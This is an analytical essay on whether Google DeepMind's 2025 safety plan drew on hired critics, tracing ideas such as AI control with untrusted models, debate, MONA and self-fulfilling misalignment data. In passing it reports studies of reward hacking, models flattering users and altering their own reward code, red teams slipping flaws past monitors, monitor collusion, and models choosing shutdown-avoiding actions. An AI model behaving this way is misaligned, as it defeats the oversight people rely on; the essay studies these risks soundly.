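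In machine learning, the first author has usually done the most work and the last has usually supervised it. If that convention applies here, Shah led the writing and Dragan, his manager, was the senior author. The 23 people in between are listed alphabetically by first name, which avoids arguments about rank but doesn't show who did what. Alexander Matt Turner would be third on the list however much he wrote.

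The asterisk does not make up for this, because the paper does not define what a core contributor had to do. Samuel Albanie has one, and he agreed with Filan that he worked mostly on the section about assumptions. So an asterisk can't show that someone helped devise the strategy against misalignment. Counting the former critics among the 23 would show only how many of them were involved with the document, not how much they influenced it.

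Shah and colleagues do not state who wrote which part of their paper, although large research teams often do. They thank ten people by name, along with "many other researchers at Google DeepMind", for comments on a draft. One of the ten is Lewis Smith, first author of the announcement about sparse autoencoders. Another, Rory Greig, is also an author of the paper. Many people inside the lab therefore read the draft, and comments from those not listed as authors might have changed it.

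The paragraph names nobody from outside the lab, not even the advisers at Redwood Research and Apollo Research whom Dragan and colleagues mention. The Decoder also lists both organizations as partners of the lab, but its report appears to be based on the lab's own announcement, so it adds little confirmation.

Authorship also depends on who was employed at the right time. According to a footnote, Vladimir Mikulik did his work on the paper while at Google DeepMind, which implies that he had left by publication. Jan Leike is not on the byline, although he was first author of the lab's 2018 agenda, which contained the core of amplified oversight. Two of his co-authors on that agenda, Legg and Tom Everitt, are listed. A study of the plan's thirty authors would therefore miss any credit Leike deserves for that part of it.

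Only Dragan, Shah, Flynn and Legg signed the lab's announcement of the plan, and none of them was among the 23 core contributors. They would presumably answer for the plan in public, so they are more likely than most to have got ideas adopted, though leaders sign announcements regardless of who had the ideas.

### Ten authors and where they came from

The table below covers the first and last authors, three people who had done alignment research outside the lab, three academics from other fields, and two who co-wrote the lab's 2017 paper on test environments for safety. The selection is meant to show contrasts, so its proportions are not evidence about the other twenty authors.

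The 2025 approach contains no biographies. Except for Albanie's, the posts and positions given here are general knowledge in the field, and anyone relying on one should first check it against the person's own page or CV. The table lists each joining year as unknown and gives the latest possible year, based on work or an interview that places the person at the lab. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

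| Author | Previous or parallel post | Year of joining | Earlier public position | Does "critic" fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rohin Shah | Doctoral researcher, CHAI | Unknown; by 2022 | Questioned a leading argument that advanced AI must be goal-directed | Partly |
| Neel Nanda | Anthropic, then independent research | Unknown; by 2024 | Promoted reverse-engineering the insides of models | Barely |
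| Alexander Matt Turner | Postdoctoral researcher, CHAI | Unknown; by April 2025 | Argued that training an agent with a reward need not make it want the reward | Yes |
| Scott Emmons | Doctoral researcher, CHAI | Unknown; by April 2025 | Co-wrote work on how training on human feedback can encourage deception | Yes |
| Samuel Albanie | Assistant professor, computer vision | Unknown; by late 2024 | No well-known position on alignment | No |
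| Raluca Ada Popa | Professor of computer security, Berkeley | Unknown; by April 2025 | Built databases that keep data secret from their own administrators | No |
| Noah Goodman | Professor of psychology and computer science, Stanford | Unknown; by April 2025 | Modelled human reasoning and language | No |
| Victoria Krakovna | Doctoral researcher in statistics, Harvard | Unknown; by 2017 | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk | Barely |
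| Tom Everitt | Doctoral researcher, Australian National University | Unknown; by 2018 | Studied how agents can corrupt their own reward | Partly |
| Anca Dragan | Professor of robotics, Berkeley | Unknown; by August 2024 | Proposed that robots treat a stated goal as uncertain evidence of what people want | Partly |

Turner and Emmons best fit the label "hired critic", because each had criticised a standard method or a standard way of thinking about it. Shah, Everitt and Dragan qualify only if proposing an alternative or disputing a common argument is enough. By that looser definition, nearly any alignment researcher would count as a critic, since the field grew out of objections to how people were building AI. More of DeepMind's hires would then be critics, but each would be weaker evidence that its safety approach came from hiring critics.

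The missing joining dates matter most for Turner and Emmons. If either joined after August 2024, when the team published its case for robust training and monitoring, he cannot have brought that case to the team. The dates would be easy to establish and could rule out more than reading more old essays would.

Four of the ten, Shah, Turner, Emmons and Dragan, had ties to CHAI, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. People who shared an office, seminars and supervisors may bring the same idea to a lab, so their four endorsements are closer to one source than to four. These ties also make selection more plausible. A lab that repeatedly recruits from one group probably already likes that group's outlook, and the new staff will then look influential when the plan matches their views.

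Nanda worked on interpretability at Anthropic before he joined Google DeepMind. If he brought a method or a priority with him, the lab would have acquired a rival's idea by hiring someone, and "hiring" and "imitation" would each describe only part of what happened.

Popa, who was not an alignment critic, has the career that most closely matches the newest idea in the plan. Her databases protect information from the people who run them, and a database administrator is a textbook untrusted insider. She is also one of the 23 core contributors. The match is weak evidence that she was the source of the idea, because insider threats are such a basic topic in computer security that almost any security specialist would match, including the engineers Google already employed. There is also no public statement of which sections she worked on.

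### Albanie on the assumptions

Albanie and Filan recorded their interview soon after the paper's release, though it came out in July 2025. Albanie said that writing the paper had made him work through assumptions already implicit in the team's research. His main example was the assumption that capabilities would grow smoothly, which people had stated loosely in conversation and based research on. He had to ask what evidence supported it and under what circumstances the team should abandon it.

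By this account, the people who wrote the assumptions section turned existing working beliefs into arguments rather than inventing the main ideas themselves. This is credible partly because it gives Albanie a smaller role than he could have claimed. But it does not explain one change. Members of the Alignment Team disagreed in 2022 about whether progress would be smooth, yet by late 2024 Albanie could describe smoothness as an implicit assumption. Evidence may have persuaded the doubters, they may have left, or the many people who joined in between may have already held the view. The last of these would be an effect of hiring, but it would not require a critic to have persuaded colleagues.

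Albanie also cited outside sources for the assumption that AI will keep developing much as it has. These were Hans Moravec on the importance of computing power and Rich Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which credits progress mainly to general methods that exploit computation. He said the decision to plan up to 2030 was based partly on a study by Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, which found that the inputs to AI progress could plausibly keep growing until then. Any lab could read all three, which supports convergence, but only weakly, because an author who first heard an argument from a colleague would still normally cite the best-known written version.

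Working on the plan also influenced one of its authors. When Filan asked how the process had shaped his thinking, Albanie said that it had led him to take runaway acceleration in AI research more seriously and to move his own work towards it. For instance, he had started learning about the security of model weights. An author who agrees with the plan in a 2026 talk may therefore have formed that view while working on it, and only earlier statements can show that they already held it.

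Albanie never mentioned who came up with the plan's unusual division of alignment into three parts. Filan pressed him for several minutes on the logic of the division, and Albanie explained what each part was for and conceded that two of them overlap. He may not have known who came up with it, since he had mostly worked on another section.

His remark about maturity was also conditional, since he never said outright that the plan contained nothing new. Even if everything in it was familiar, "maturity" could describe a field that agrees because the evidence has persuaded independent groups or one that agrees because a few people have moved between them.

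### Shah on where the team's views came from

Shah gave a fuller account to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast. Wiblin, who interviewed him, dates the recording to 4 December 2025, eight months after the plan appeared. Play Podcasts lists the episode under 2 June 2026. As the plan's first author and head of the team behind much of it, Shah is the best-placed person to have spoken at length. He stressed that his opinions were his own, not Google's.

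Nobody asked him directly where the plan's ideas had come from. He discussed their origins only while answering other questions, so he was less likely to be reciting a prepared story, but nobody followed up on what he said.

When asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named Redwood's work on AI control. He said the team had always planned to monitor its systems, but Redwood had added a way to evaluate how well monitoring works and, especially, the distinction between trusted and untrusted models. He said this had influenced his own thinking "quite a lot".

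A developer's most capable model might be misaligned and clever enough to hide it, so the developer does not trust it and has an older, weaker model check its work. The weaker model is less useful but also less able to scheme. To test this arrangement, a team of people plays the untrusted model and tries to cause harm, for instance by slipping a security flaw into a program, while defenders try to catch them. The developer can then compare arrangements by how much harm gets through and how much useful work survives. Shah and colleagues describe this kind of test in the 2025 approach and warn that a monitor could fail by colluding with the model it monitors.

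Shah says that his team had always planned to monitor its models, and he credits a particular distinction to an outside group. His word is stronger evidence for the second claim than for the first. A team leader would probably say that monitoring had always been the plan even if somebody had talked him into it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, so the claim needs other support, which it has, since the lab's earlier plans mention monitoring. He had much less reason to credit the outside group unless it really had influenced him. If the probabilities there are 0.5 and 0.1, the ratio is 5.

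One serious limitation of Shah's answer is that he was asked about *outside* research, so he could not have named a colleague. His answer would have been the same even if a new member of his team had argued for control as effectively as Redwood did.

Later in the interview he said the paper covered the untrusted insider in less detail than he would have liked because the team's thinking was less developed at the time. He described the idea as the same control work that Redwood does, but with more attention to the infrastructure it requires. An AI agent should have its own identity, separate from that of the employee who starts it. It should begin with few permissions and give a written reason for each additional one it requests, so that investigators can later check whether it lied.

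This suggests a plausible history for the remaining idea most likely to have arrived late. The team already intended to monitor its models, Redwood supplied a framework for monitoring a hostile model, and people who knew Google's systems worked out what that would require in practice. On this reading, the main outside influence came from people the lab had not hired. The evidence doesn't establish who first put the insider comparison into a draft, or whether a hire championed Redwood's work inside the lab.

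Shah was also modest about MONA, one of his team's own methods, which is meant to stop an AI from cheating through a series of steps. Suppose a model writes software tests and then a program that must pass them. Ordinary training rewards the tests partly on how the program does later, so the model can learn to write easy tests. Under MONA, an overseer rewards the tests only on how useful they look at the time, so the model gains no reward from making them easy, even if the overseer would not have spotted the trick.

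Shah called the basic idea "very old" and said that people had long known it as process supervision. He mainly credited his team with showing that it works with existing language models. Researchers rarely understate the novelty of their own work, so this is good evidence that the idea did not originate with his team. The team's results still mattered to the plan, because they gave the lab a reason to use an idea the field already had.

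He was equally ready to say when an outside idea was new to his team. He said research on predicting benchmark scores across many models had opened an area the team had not really been thinking about. His remark about monitoring was therefore not just his stock response to all outside work.

### Colleagues, capabilities and the need for implementers

Some of Shah's other remarks count against the idea that persuasive individuals drove the lab's views. The lab used to survey its researchers on safety and ask what had changed their minds. Shah told 80,000 Hours that, with one exception, they all pointed to an improvement in AI capabilities, such as the release of GPT-4. If he remembers correctly, researchers who came to care about safety mostly attributed this to evidence that everyone in the field could see, as one would expect from field-wide convergence.

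However, the survey covered why researchers took safety seriously, not why they preferred one safety method to another. People may also recall a striking product launch more easily than months of lunchtime conversations with a worried colleague.

Jailbreaks are a more concrete case. A year or two earlier, outside researchers had cited them as proof that companies could not align their models. According to Shah, Google DeepMind had not tried to prevent them, because it did not think its models were capable enough for misuse to be a serious worry, and it started trying once they were. Published criticism seems to have had little effect here until the models became more capable. However, a lab that had tried and failed to prevent jailbreaks might also say it had not tried.

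Shah also described a complete reversal of opinion about whether models should learn from alignment research. Two or three years before the interview, people had wanted to add it to the training data so that models could help with the research. By December 2025, the prevailing view was that developers should filter much of it out, because it might teach a model to imitate a malicious AI or tell it in detail which safeguards it would have to evade. Somebody, inside the lab or elsewhere, must have argued for the change first, but Shah did not identify them. He attributed the old view to "people" and the new one to current opinion. Researchers often describe their field this way, which makes convergence look tidier than it was.

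Shah also said that his team had more trouble implementing ideas than coming up with them. Over the previous year or two, he said, it had needed people who would do the obvious thing and get it into use more than people who would look for the ideal solution and write a paper about it. If so, anyone the team recruited from about 2024 onwards was probably hired more to carry out plans than to rethink them, which makes it less likely that a very late hire supplied a major idea. This applies much less to people who joined earlier, when by his account the team cared more about research.

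Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change meant to improve safety can interfere with any of them. Shah concluded that the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. An engineer who gets one of those changes adopted may do more to advance an idea than the person who thought of it, even if the engineer has never published any criticism.

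The people with authority are a different group. Shah described his team's role in model release decisions as advisory. If he objects, he takes the objection to Dragan, who began as head of safety and by then co-led the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agrees, she takes it further up, and Google's chief executive can overrule them both. In about 2023, before the plan existed, 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind and trying to fairly hear out both AI doomers and doubters* had already covered the point that the field's knowledge is useful only if a lab's management chooses the right alignment methods. A critic could persuade the whole safety team without changing what the company does. Writing a research plan presumably requires less agreement from above than delaying a product, so critics may have had more influence on the plan than on Gemini.

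### Why insiders get influence wrong

Both interviews took place after the paper was finished. Shah said he had expected since at least 2019 that powerful AI would require reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. That may well be right, and his writing from the time could confirm it. But once people know how something turned out, they commonly remember having been surer of their expectations and plans than they were.

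People usually exaggerate their own part because they want credit, so modest statements like Shah's about MONA deserve extra weight. A team leader's modesty is harder to interpret, because praising the group is polite and good for morale, and it can hide the fact that one person did the persuading.

Loyalty probably affects some explanations more than others. An employee can much more easily say that an idea came from colleagues, experiments or the wider field than that the company copied a competitor or chose a method because it would not delay a product. Shah was unusually frank, and even agreed that outsiders might do well to model AI companies as apathetic about safety. Still, insiders' silence about imitation and commercial motives is very weak evidence that these played no part.

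Some of the best evidence is confidential. Shah described Google as "very paranoid" about anything it says it is doing, and he corrected his interviewer for calling the plan's contents commitments. People who work under those conditions are unlikely to share old drafts or say which colleagues lost arguments over them.

Political scientists have the same trouble when they study lobbying. In 2008 Andreas Dür compared three ways of measuring interest groups' influence in the European Union: tracing the process, asking participants who was influential, and checking how close the outcome came to what each group wanted. Asking is quick and can reveal private pressure, but it measures perceptions of influence. Groups may also overstate their success to impress their members, or understate it to avoid alarming their opponents. Comparing outcomes with wishes avoids that problem, but a group may get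 what it wanted for reasons unconnected with its lobbying. Dür recommended combining the methods.

Luck in this sense is very close to convergence. If Turner or Emmons got the plan he wanted because most of the field wanted it too, his old papers would match it even though he had no influence on it. The case for Redwood's influence is stronger because two methods agree: Shah says the distinction between trusted and untrusted models influenced him, and the plan uses it. The third method, process tracing, would still require evidence of when the distinction entered the team's documents and who introduced it.

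### What to ask an insider

"Who influenced the plan?" is a poor question. It invites every bias at once, and a polite author will answer that many people did. A better one concerns a single idea and a change in the text: *what did the team's draft say before it treated the model as an untrusted insider, and what made you change it?*

Insiders' answers should differ depending on which explanation is right. If a hire was responsible, there should be an earlier draft without the idea, a record of its being added after the hire arrived, and some colleagues who needed persuading. Under convergence, the insider may struggle to identify a moment of change, because the idea was in the first draft or several people suggested it separately. If DeepMind imitated a rival, the change should have come soon after the rival's publication, probably with a link to it in the discussion. Redwood's influence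 would look similar, but the link would be to a nonprofit's work. If an experiment prompted the change, it would have its own date and results. If corporate priorities did, the request would have come from outside the safety team, perhaps from lawyers or product managers.

This question works better than the others because the answer refers to documents and a second insider can contradict it. It is worth asking someone who opposed the change and, separately, someone who has left, such as Mikulik. A former employee has less reason to be loyal, although confidentiality may still bind him. The interviewer should also ask who else was pressing for the change at the time, because the idea might have been adopted anyway.

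## Earlier public writing, traced idea by idea

Google DeepMind has not published the drafts that would show its plan before each idea was added. Earlier essays and papers are weaker evidence, but they are public and most are dated. Their main weakness is that resemblances between an old essay and a 2025 plan are easy to find and often aren't evidence of influence.

### What a match needs before it counts

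A match between a hire's earlier writing and the plan is worth counting only if the idea is specific, the writing predates both the hire and the plan, and few other people held the idea.

The idea that AI should help people supervise AI is too vague to trace, because it covers at least half a dozen proposals. A proposal to have two copies of a model attack each other's answers in front of a human judge is specific enough, since most people who wanted better supervision did not suggest it.

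If a hire published an idea before joining the lab, the lab may have acquired it by hiring them. If they published it after joining, they may still have persuaded their colleagues, but the lab did not bring in an outside critique, and the idea may have come from those colleagues.

An idea's rarity needs checking both when its author joined the lab and when the lab was writing the plan. If few people held the idea at the first date, the author may well have brought it in. The plan depended on the author only if few others held the idea by the second date. Alignment researchers read the same forums and papers, so an idea that was rare in 2019 could be common by 2025.

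A match is also weaker evidence when the person has written a lot. For several years from 2018, Shah wrote a newsletter that summarised new alignment research. Much of the plan has some counterpart there, so a match with his old writing is almost no evidence that an idea came from him unless he argued for it himself.

Even if a match passes all these checks, the hire is only a possible source of the idea, because a lab can learn of a published idea without hiring its author.

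### Text that predicts misaligned AI

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet. Some of that text predicts that AI will be hard to align. Shah and colleagues warn that a model could absorb this as a fact about powerful AI systems and act accordingly, making the prediction self-fulfilling. They suggest filtering "AI doom" text out of the training data or suppressing its effects in some other way. They support this argument by citing Turner, a co-author of the plan and one of the two who best fit the label "hired critic".

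Turner was almost certainly already on the staff when he published this idea, so this is a case of an employee influencing colleagues, although the idea is specific and slightly odd, like something a critic might have brought in. He made the argument under the username TurnTrout in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), posted on 2 March 2025 on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. The plan appeared a month later with Turner as a core contributor, and hardly anyone could join a lab and earn that credit on a 145-page paper within a month.

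Others had also published the main parts of the argument. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues trained a model on descriptions of a fictional company's chatbot, including the fact that it answered in German. When asked to play the chatbot, the model answered in German, although the request never mentioned the language. It had acted on a fact it read in training, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. Gwern Branwen's 2022 story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* had already described an AI that turns dangerous partly because of what it has read about dangerous AI.

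In January 2025 Hu, Wright and colleagues tested a closely related claim at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They trained models on documents that discussed a tendency of Anthropic's Claude to do this but did not demonstrate it. This could increase or decrease the models' reward hacking. Hu and colleagues asked readers to treat the work as preliminary, but Shah and colleagues cite it as support. A week after the paper appeared, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded more generally that publishing descriptions of AI threats may make AI systems more likely to carry them out.

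The worry was therefore public before Turner's post, and at least one person outside the lab took only a week to draw the conclusion from the experiment. If Turner had never joined, another team member could have read Anthropic's result and written much the same passage.

Turner may still have shaped how his colleagues thought about the problem. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended discretion, whereas he wanted developers to change their training data. After a commenter objected that readers might blame people for discussing AI risk at all, he added a note saying that pessimists should keep sharing their opinions. *Self fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, a copy of his post with its comments, preserves the exchange. The plan also proposes changing the data, but a lab controls its own training data and not what other people publish, so it would probably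 have preferred that remedy anyway.

Shah gave 80,000 Hours two reasons for filtering alignment research out of training data. Turner's post opens with the same two concerns, that training data might make an AI more "evil" and better at getting around security, monitoring and control. This match is more telling because it covers both reasons. But Shah spoke nine months after the post and credited nobody, and by then many people had repeated both arguments.

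The passage relies on work from the first three months of 2025, so DeepMind was still adding material, or at least references, in the last weeks before publication. A researcher who arrived too late to influence the plan's structure could still have contributed a subsection.

Some readers of Turner's post doubted that the effect would matter much. One commenter, Raemon, expected a highly capable AI to rediscover deception on its own, whatever its developers filtered out. He also wanted to use moderately superhuman AI to align more powerful systems, which would require it to understand how alignment fails. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a similar drawback and suggest training a separate model, under tighter security, to help with alignment research. Another commenter questioned Turner's example of a model whose answer was influenced by a passage about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: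 A Space Odyssey*. The commenter took the next most influential passage as a sign that the model understood self-preservation without stories about AI. Turner himself told Transformer, in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, report what they call the first controlled study of the effect. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and varied the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they discarded about 9% of the main training data to remove most discussion of AI and negative portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. They trained two more on ordinary text plus roughly 1% of invented documents, in which AI systems facing high-stakes decisions behaved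 either badly or well.

They then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with an aligned action and a misaligned one. The misaligned action always had some practical appeal, such as letting the AI avoid being shut down. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other scenarios tested whether any effect extended to situations the documents did not cover.

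| What the model read | Misaligned choices, targeted scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text was not far from guessing on the targeted scenarios. The extra stories about bad AI shifted its result there by only six points and had no effect on the other scenarios. Filtering made a clearer difference, which better supports the original worry, although the filter removed neutral discussion of AI along with the gloomy predictions. Adding good examples had by far the largest effect.

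Tice and colleagues next gave all four models the same further training in helpfulness and safety. When the models were also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one first trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra stories about bad AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a simple self-fulfilling prophecy. The researchers suggest that early exposure to the bad behaviour may have made it easier for later training to remove. Adding examples of well-behaved AI lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by at most four percentage points.

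*Alignment Pretraining* was a poster at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, but its evidence comes from small models answering multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the honest option in a one-paragraph scenario may not behave honestly over a long task with real consequences.

The 2025 approach mentioned filtering first, but this evidence favours adding good examples instead. The lab has since explored that too, in a project Shah and Farquhar listed in July 2026 that uses invented documents to instil positive principles in models. These later results could not have influenced the plan, but they make it likely that the lab would eventually have taken up the subject without Turner. He probably did affect when it entered the plan and how his colleagues framed it.

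### Debate, after its inventor left

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate in 2018, while all three worked at OpenAI. Irving moved to DeepMind around the turn of 2020 and left in 2024 for the UK government's AI Safety Institute (both dates are general knowledge in the field). His name is not on the 2025 paper, but in it Shah and colleagues write that they plan to focus their oversight work "most heavily on debate".

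Irving was a hired critic by the definition used for the plan's authors. Before DeepMind hired him, he had proposed an alternative to having people rate AI outputs directly, and few others were working on that alternative in 2018.

Debate is meant to get a reliable judgement from someone who can't check the whole answer. Suppose an AI drafts a contract several thousand pages long, which would take a lawyer a very long time to read. A second AI can point to a few lines and explain what is wrong with them. If the lawyer can't tell whether that criticism is fair, the first AI replies, and the exchange continues until it reaches a point the lawyer can judge.

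Computer scientists have an idealised version of this argument. A computer can solve problems in the class P in a reasonable time. For problems in the class NP, it can check a proposed solution in a reasonable time, even if finding one might take far longer. Asking a person to evaluate an answer, rather than write one, resembles the step from P to NP. Debate reaches PSPACE, which experts believe is much larger than NP. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. The judge follows only one path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. Perfect debaters would choose each step with the whole tree in mind, so a false claim anywhere in it would give the honest side somewhere to attack.

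The result depends on lies being easier to expose than to get away with, which may not hold for real debates. A dishonest debater might claim something in one line of argument and deny it in another. In 2022 Barnes and Christiano published a way to catch this, in which a debater can wipe the opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask the opponent to commit to an answer. A dishonest debater can also split a claim into many parts, one of them false, so that neither side knows which, and the honest side has to guess where to attack. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

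Irving cannot have introduced DeepMind to debate, because the November 2018 agenda by Leike and his colleagues had discussed it before he arrived, as an alternative to their own proposal. The lab was also already pursuing a related method, recursive reward modelling. Irving may have brought expertise in debate and turned a paper his new colleagues had read into a research programme. For example, in 2023 he and Jonah Brown-Cohen, later a co-author of the plan, published a version of debate that made the honest debater's task computationally manageable.

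The experimental results available by April 2025 were too weak to explain why the lab chose debate as its main focus. Several experiments used a reading test in which the judge could see only short quotations from the passage. In two early studies, debates between people did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In a later study, debate worked with skilled human debaters but failed when GPT-4 replaced them. Training models to debate each other improved accuracy by about 4% in another study. An attempt to help non-programmers judge arguments about code had mostly negative results.

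Shah and colleagues say they chose debate because the theory lets them study parts of the problem before superhuman AI exists, and because they can test some of it with current language models. They say debate's theoretical properties make them more hopeful about it than about weak-to-strong generalisation, which accepts imperfect supervision and tries to get a model to generalise well from it. Those theoretical properties are the main contribution of the 2018 paper. Their reliance on them is a better link to Irving's earlier work than the plan's use of debate alone, although anyone at the lab could have found the same theory persuasive.

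Interest in debate grew after Irving left. Two years after his departure, Shah and Farquhar wrote that the oversight team was putting most of its effort into debate, "especially more recently". Debate therefore didn't keep its place only because Irving was there to defend it, and the people who stayed must have had their own reasons to continue.

If hiring Irving built up the lab's expertise in debate, it could have affected the plan even after he left. By 2024 the lab employed people who had spent years on debate, some of them as his collaborators, and a team usually continues with what it knows how to do. He also kept contributing. In 2025 he and Brown-Cohen co-wrote a paper on prover-estimator debate, which addresses obfuscated arguments by letting the opponent give probabilities for the smaller claims. The dishonest side then has to say which probability is wrong, and its own obfuscation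 prevents it from doing so. Shah and Farquhar list this among the team's advances.

A stronger test would compare the lab's staff and projects on debate in 2019 with those in 2021. If work on debate began soon after Irving joined, and his new colleagues had no similar project under way, he was probably the reason the lab started it. By 2025 several other groups were studying debate, so the plan could have included it without him, but would have been less likely to make it the main focus.

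### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

The idea behind MONA, a training method that removes the reward for a multi-step cheat, goes back to at least 2014, when Christiano described approval-directed agents. Such an agent chooses the action that a human overseer would rate most highly after careful thought, instead of the one it predicts will lead to the best result. The overseer can still favour actions whose benefits come later, so the agent can take part in long-term plans without learning to pursue distant outcomes for itself.

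Training an agent only on short-term results removes many opportunities to cheat, but could leave it unable to do anything that requires planning. Approval is meant to restore that ability. In the example of an AI that writes its own software tests, people can often recognise a valuable test they would not have thought of, so Shah and colleagues think this kind of feedback might still work when the AI is more capable than its overseer.

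The idea had reached DeepMind by 2018, when Leike and his colleagues discussed agents that optimize only for immediate reward. In 2019, David Krueger, Leike and others warned that rewarding a learner only for immediate results was not enough to prevent it from acquiring an incentive to influence the future. They showed that it might still acquire one if an outer process kept selecting the learners that did best over a longer period.

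In 2020 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind dealt with another weakness, that an agent might tamper with the approval itself. In their method, the agent takes one action in the world but asks for feedback on another, chosen separately. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, the corrupted rating does not specifically reward that action. Co-authors Krakovna, Everitt and Legg later signed the 2025 approach.

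Sebastian Farquhar, Shah and others then tested short-sighted training with approval on language-model agents in their MONA paper of January 2025. They found that it could prevent multi-step reward hacking, including in the software example. Shah and colleagues say that nobody had tested most of their proposals for limiting optimisation in frontier systems, and they call this one a notable exception. They also warn that short-sighted training may reduce performance and that a very capable agent could still exploit the overseer's approval.

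Christiano, who never worked for DeepMind, had the central idea. The lab read it, spent years finding problems and possible remedies, and had just got results from language models when it published the plan. Hiring contributed in that recruits did much of this work. But nothing in this sequence required a critic to join and persuade a reluctant lab, and the 2025 results gave the lab its own reason to include the method.

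This also shows why an investigator who matches an idea to an old essay needs to trace the idea's history since then. If Christiano had joined the lab in 2024, his 2014 proposal would have looked like a perfect match because it was specific, early and rare when he wrote it. An investigator who stopped at that match would have credited his hiring for an idea the lab had been working on for years.

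### A critique that stayed outside the plan

Many researchers divide alignment into an outer problem, specifying a training objective that captures what people want, and an inner problem, making the trained system pursue that objective. In December 2022, before he joined Google DeepMind, Turner published an essay arguing that this division turns one hard problem into two extremely hard ones.

Turner objected to treating the objective as a description of the desired goal. That approach requires developers to write an objective with no flaws that a very capable system could exploit, then make the system care about exactly that objective. Turner thought neither step was necessary, because he saw rewards as tools for shaping how a system thinks. A teacher's praise can lead a pupil to care about mathematics without ever caring about praise, even if the praise is an imperfect measure of mathematical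 ability. On this view, developers should ask which training would produce the values they want.

Shah and colleagues name two sources of misalignment that resemble the two problems. In specification gaming, the rewards or training data encourage something the designers did not want. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns an unintended goal that fits its training but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. Most of the first line of defence follows the same division, with amplified oversight for flawed rewards and robust training for unfamiliar conditions.

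The two divisions differ. The plan counts faulty training data as a specification problem, whereas the outer problem is usually about the objective alone. Goal misgeneralisation concerns what a system does in new situations, while the inner problem originally concerned a system that had developed its own objective and was searching for ways to achieve it. Shah and colleagues also say the two sources can combine, and describe an experiment in which models learned to exploit minor flaws, for example by flattering users, and occasionally went on to alter the code that set their own rewards.

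Some of the plan is compatible with Turner's alternative. In their discussion of robust training, Shah and colleagues ask what data is necessary and sufficient to produce an aligned model, which is close to asking what training would instil the right values. But their target for amplified oversight is feedback as good as a person could give after understanding all the AI's reasons and reflecting without limit. Such a person would be very close to the perfect judge that Turner considered unnecessary.

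DeepMind therefore kept the division that Turner had mainly criticised, even after hiring him and even though his objection was specific, public and earlier than the plan. It had separated problems of specification from problems of robustness since 2017, and its researchers had studied goal misgeneralisation before he arrived.

Signing a paper with 29 other people does not require agreement with every section. He may have argued against the division and lost, decided that the plan's looser version was acceptable, or never raised the matter because he was working on something else. Only the first possibility would show directly that he tried to influence the plan and failed.

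Researchers at the lab disagree in public. In *Notes from a talk originally given at my alma mater*, a research scientist on its Scalable Alignment team claims that getting an AI to prioritise the intended goals is not hard "as a question of computer science". Shah and colleagues accept that existing methods might be largely sufficient but also plan for the possibility that they are not, so an unusual opinion among the staff evidently does not always become the lab's position.

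### Why the misses have to count

Nearly any productive researcher will seem influential if we look only for ideas that reached the plan. Turner is a useful case because he has published many distinct proposals. *Alex Turner*, a mentor profile from the research training programme MATS, credits him with several of the proposals below. All but the last probably predate his move to the lab.

| Turner's idea | Made public | What happened to it in the 2025 approach |
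|---|---|---|
| Penalise an agent for changing what it could achieve later (attainable utility preservation) | 2018 | Absent from the discussion of limited optimisation, where it would fit best |
| Mathematical proofs that many goals give an agent reason to seek power | 2019 | The account of deceptive AI makes a related claim but cites an older source |
| Values are many separate influences, each active in particular situations (shard theory) | 2022 | Not the basis for the account of where misalignment comes from |
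| Do not divide alignment into outer and inner problems | 2022 | A related division remains |
| Change a model's behaviour by adding a pattern to its internal activity (steering vectors) | 2023 | Appears as one example of an interpretability technique |
| Predictions of misaligned AI may help to cause it | March 2025 | Gets its own short subsection |

Of his five earlier ideas, only steering vectors clearly reached the plan, and Shah and colleagues cite other researchers for that technique too. The idea that has its own subsection is the one he published while working at DeepMind. This is one person's record, and the result depends on which ideas are listed, but it does not look like a lab hiring a critic and adopting his critique.

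Reporting only the ideas that match would be misleading, because several could match without any influence from the hire. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hire has published ten unrelated ideas, and that any competent team would include each one with a probability of 0.3 whether or not it had hired that person. The expected number of matches is then three. The probability of at least one match is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, and the probability of three or more is about 62%.

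The fair comparison is with similarly prominent proposals from people the lab never hired. Some of these succeeded, including Christiano's approval feedback and Redwood's work on control. Others failed, such as Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal for "quantilizers", agents that choose at random from their best few options so that they are less likely to find an extreme way to exploit their reward. Shah and colleagues reject the idea because they expect it to reduce performance too much.

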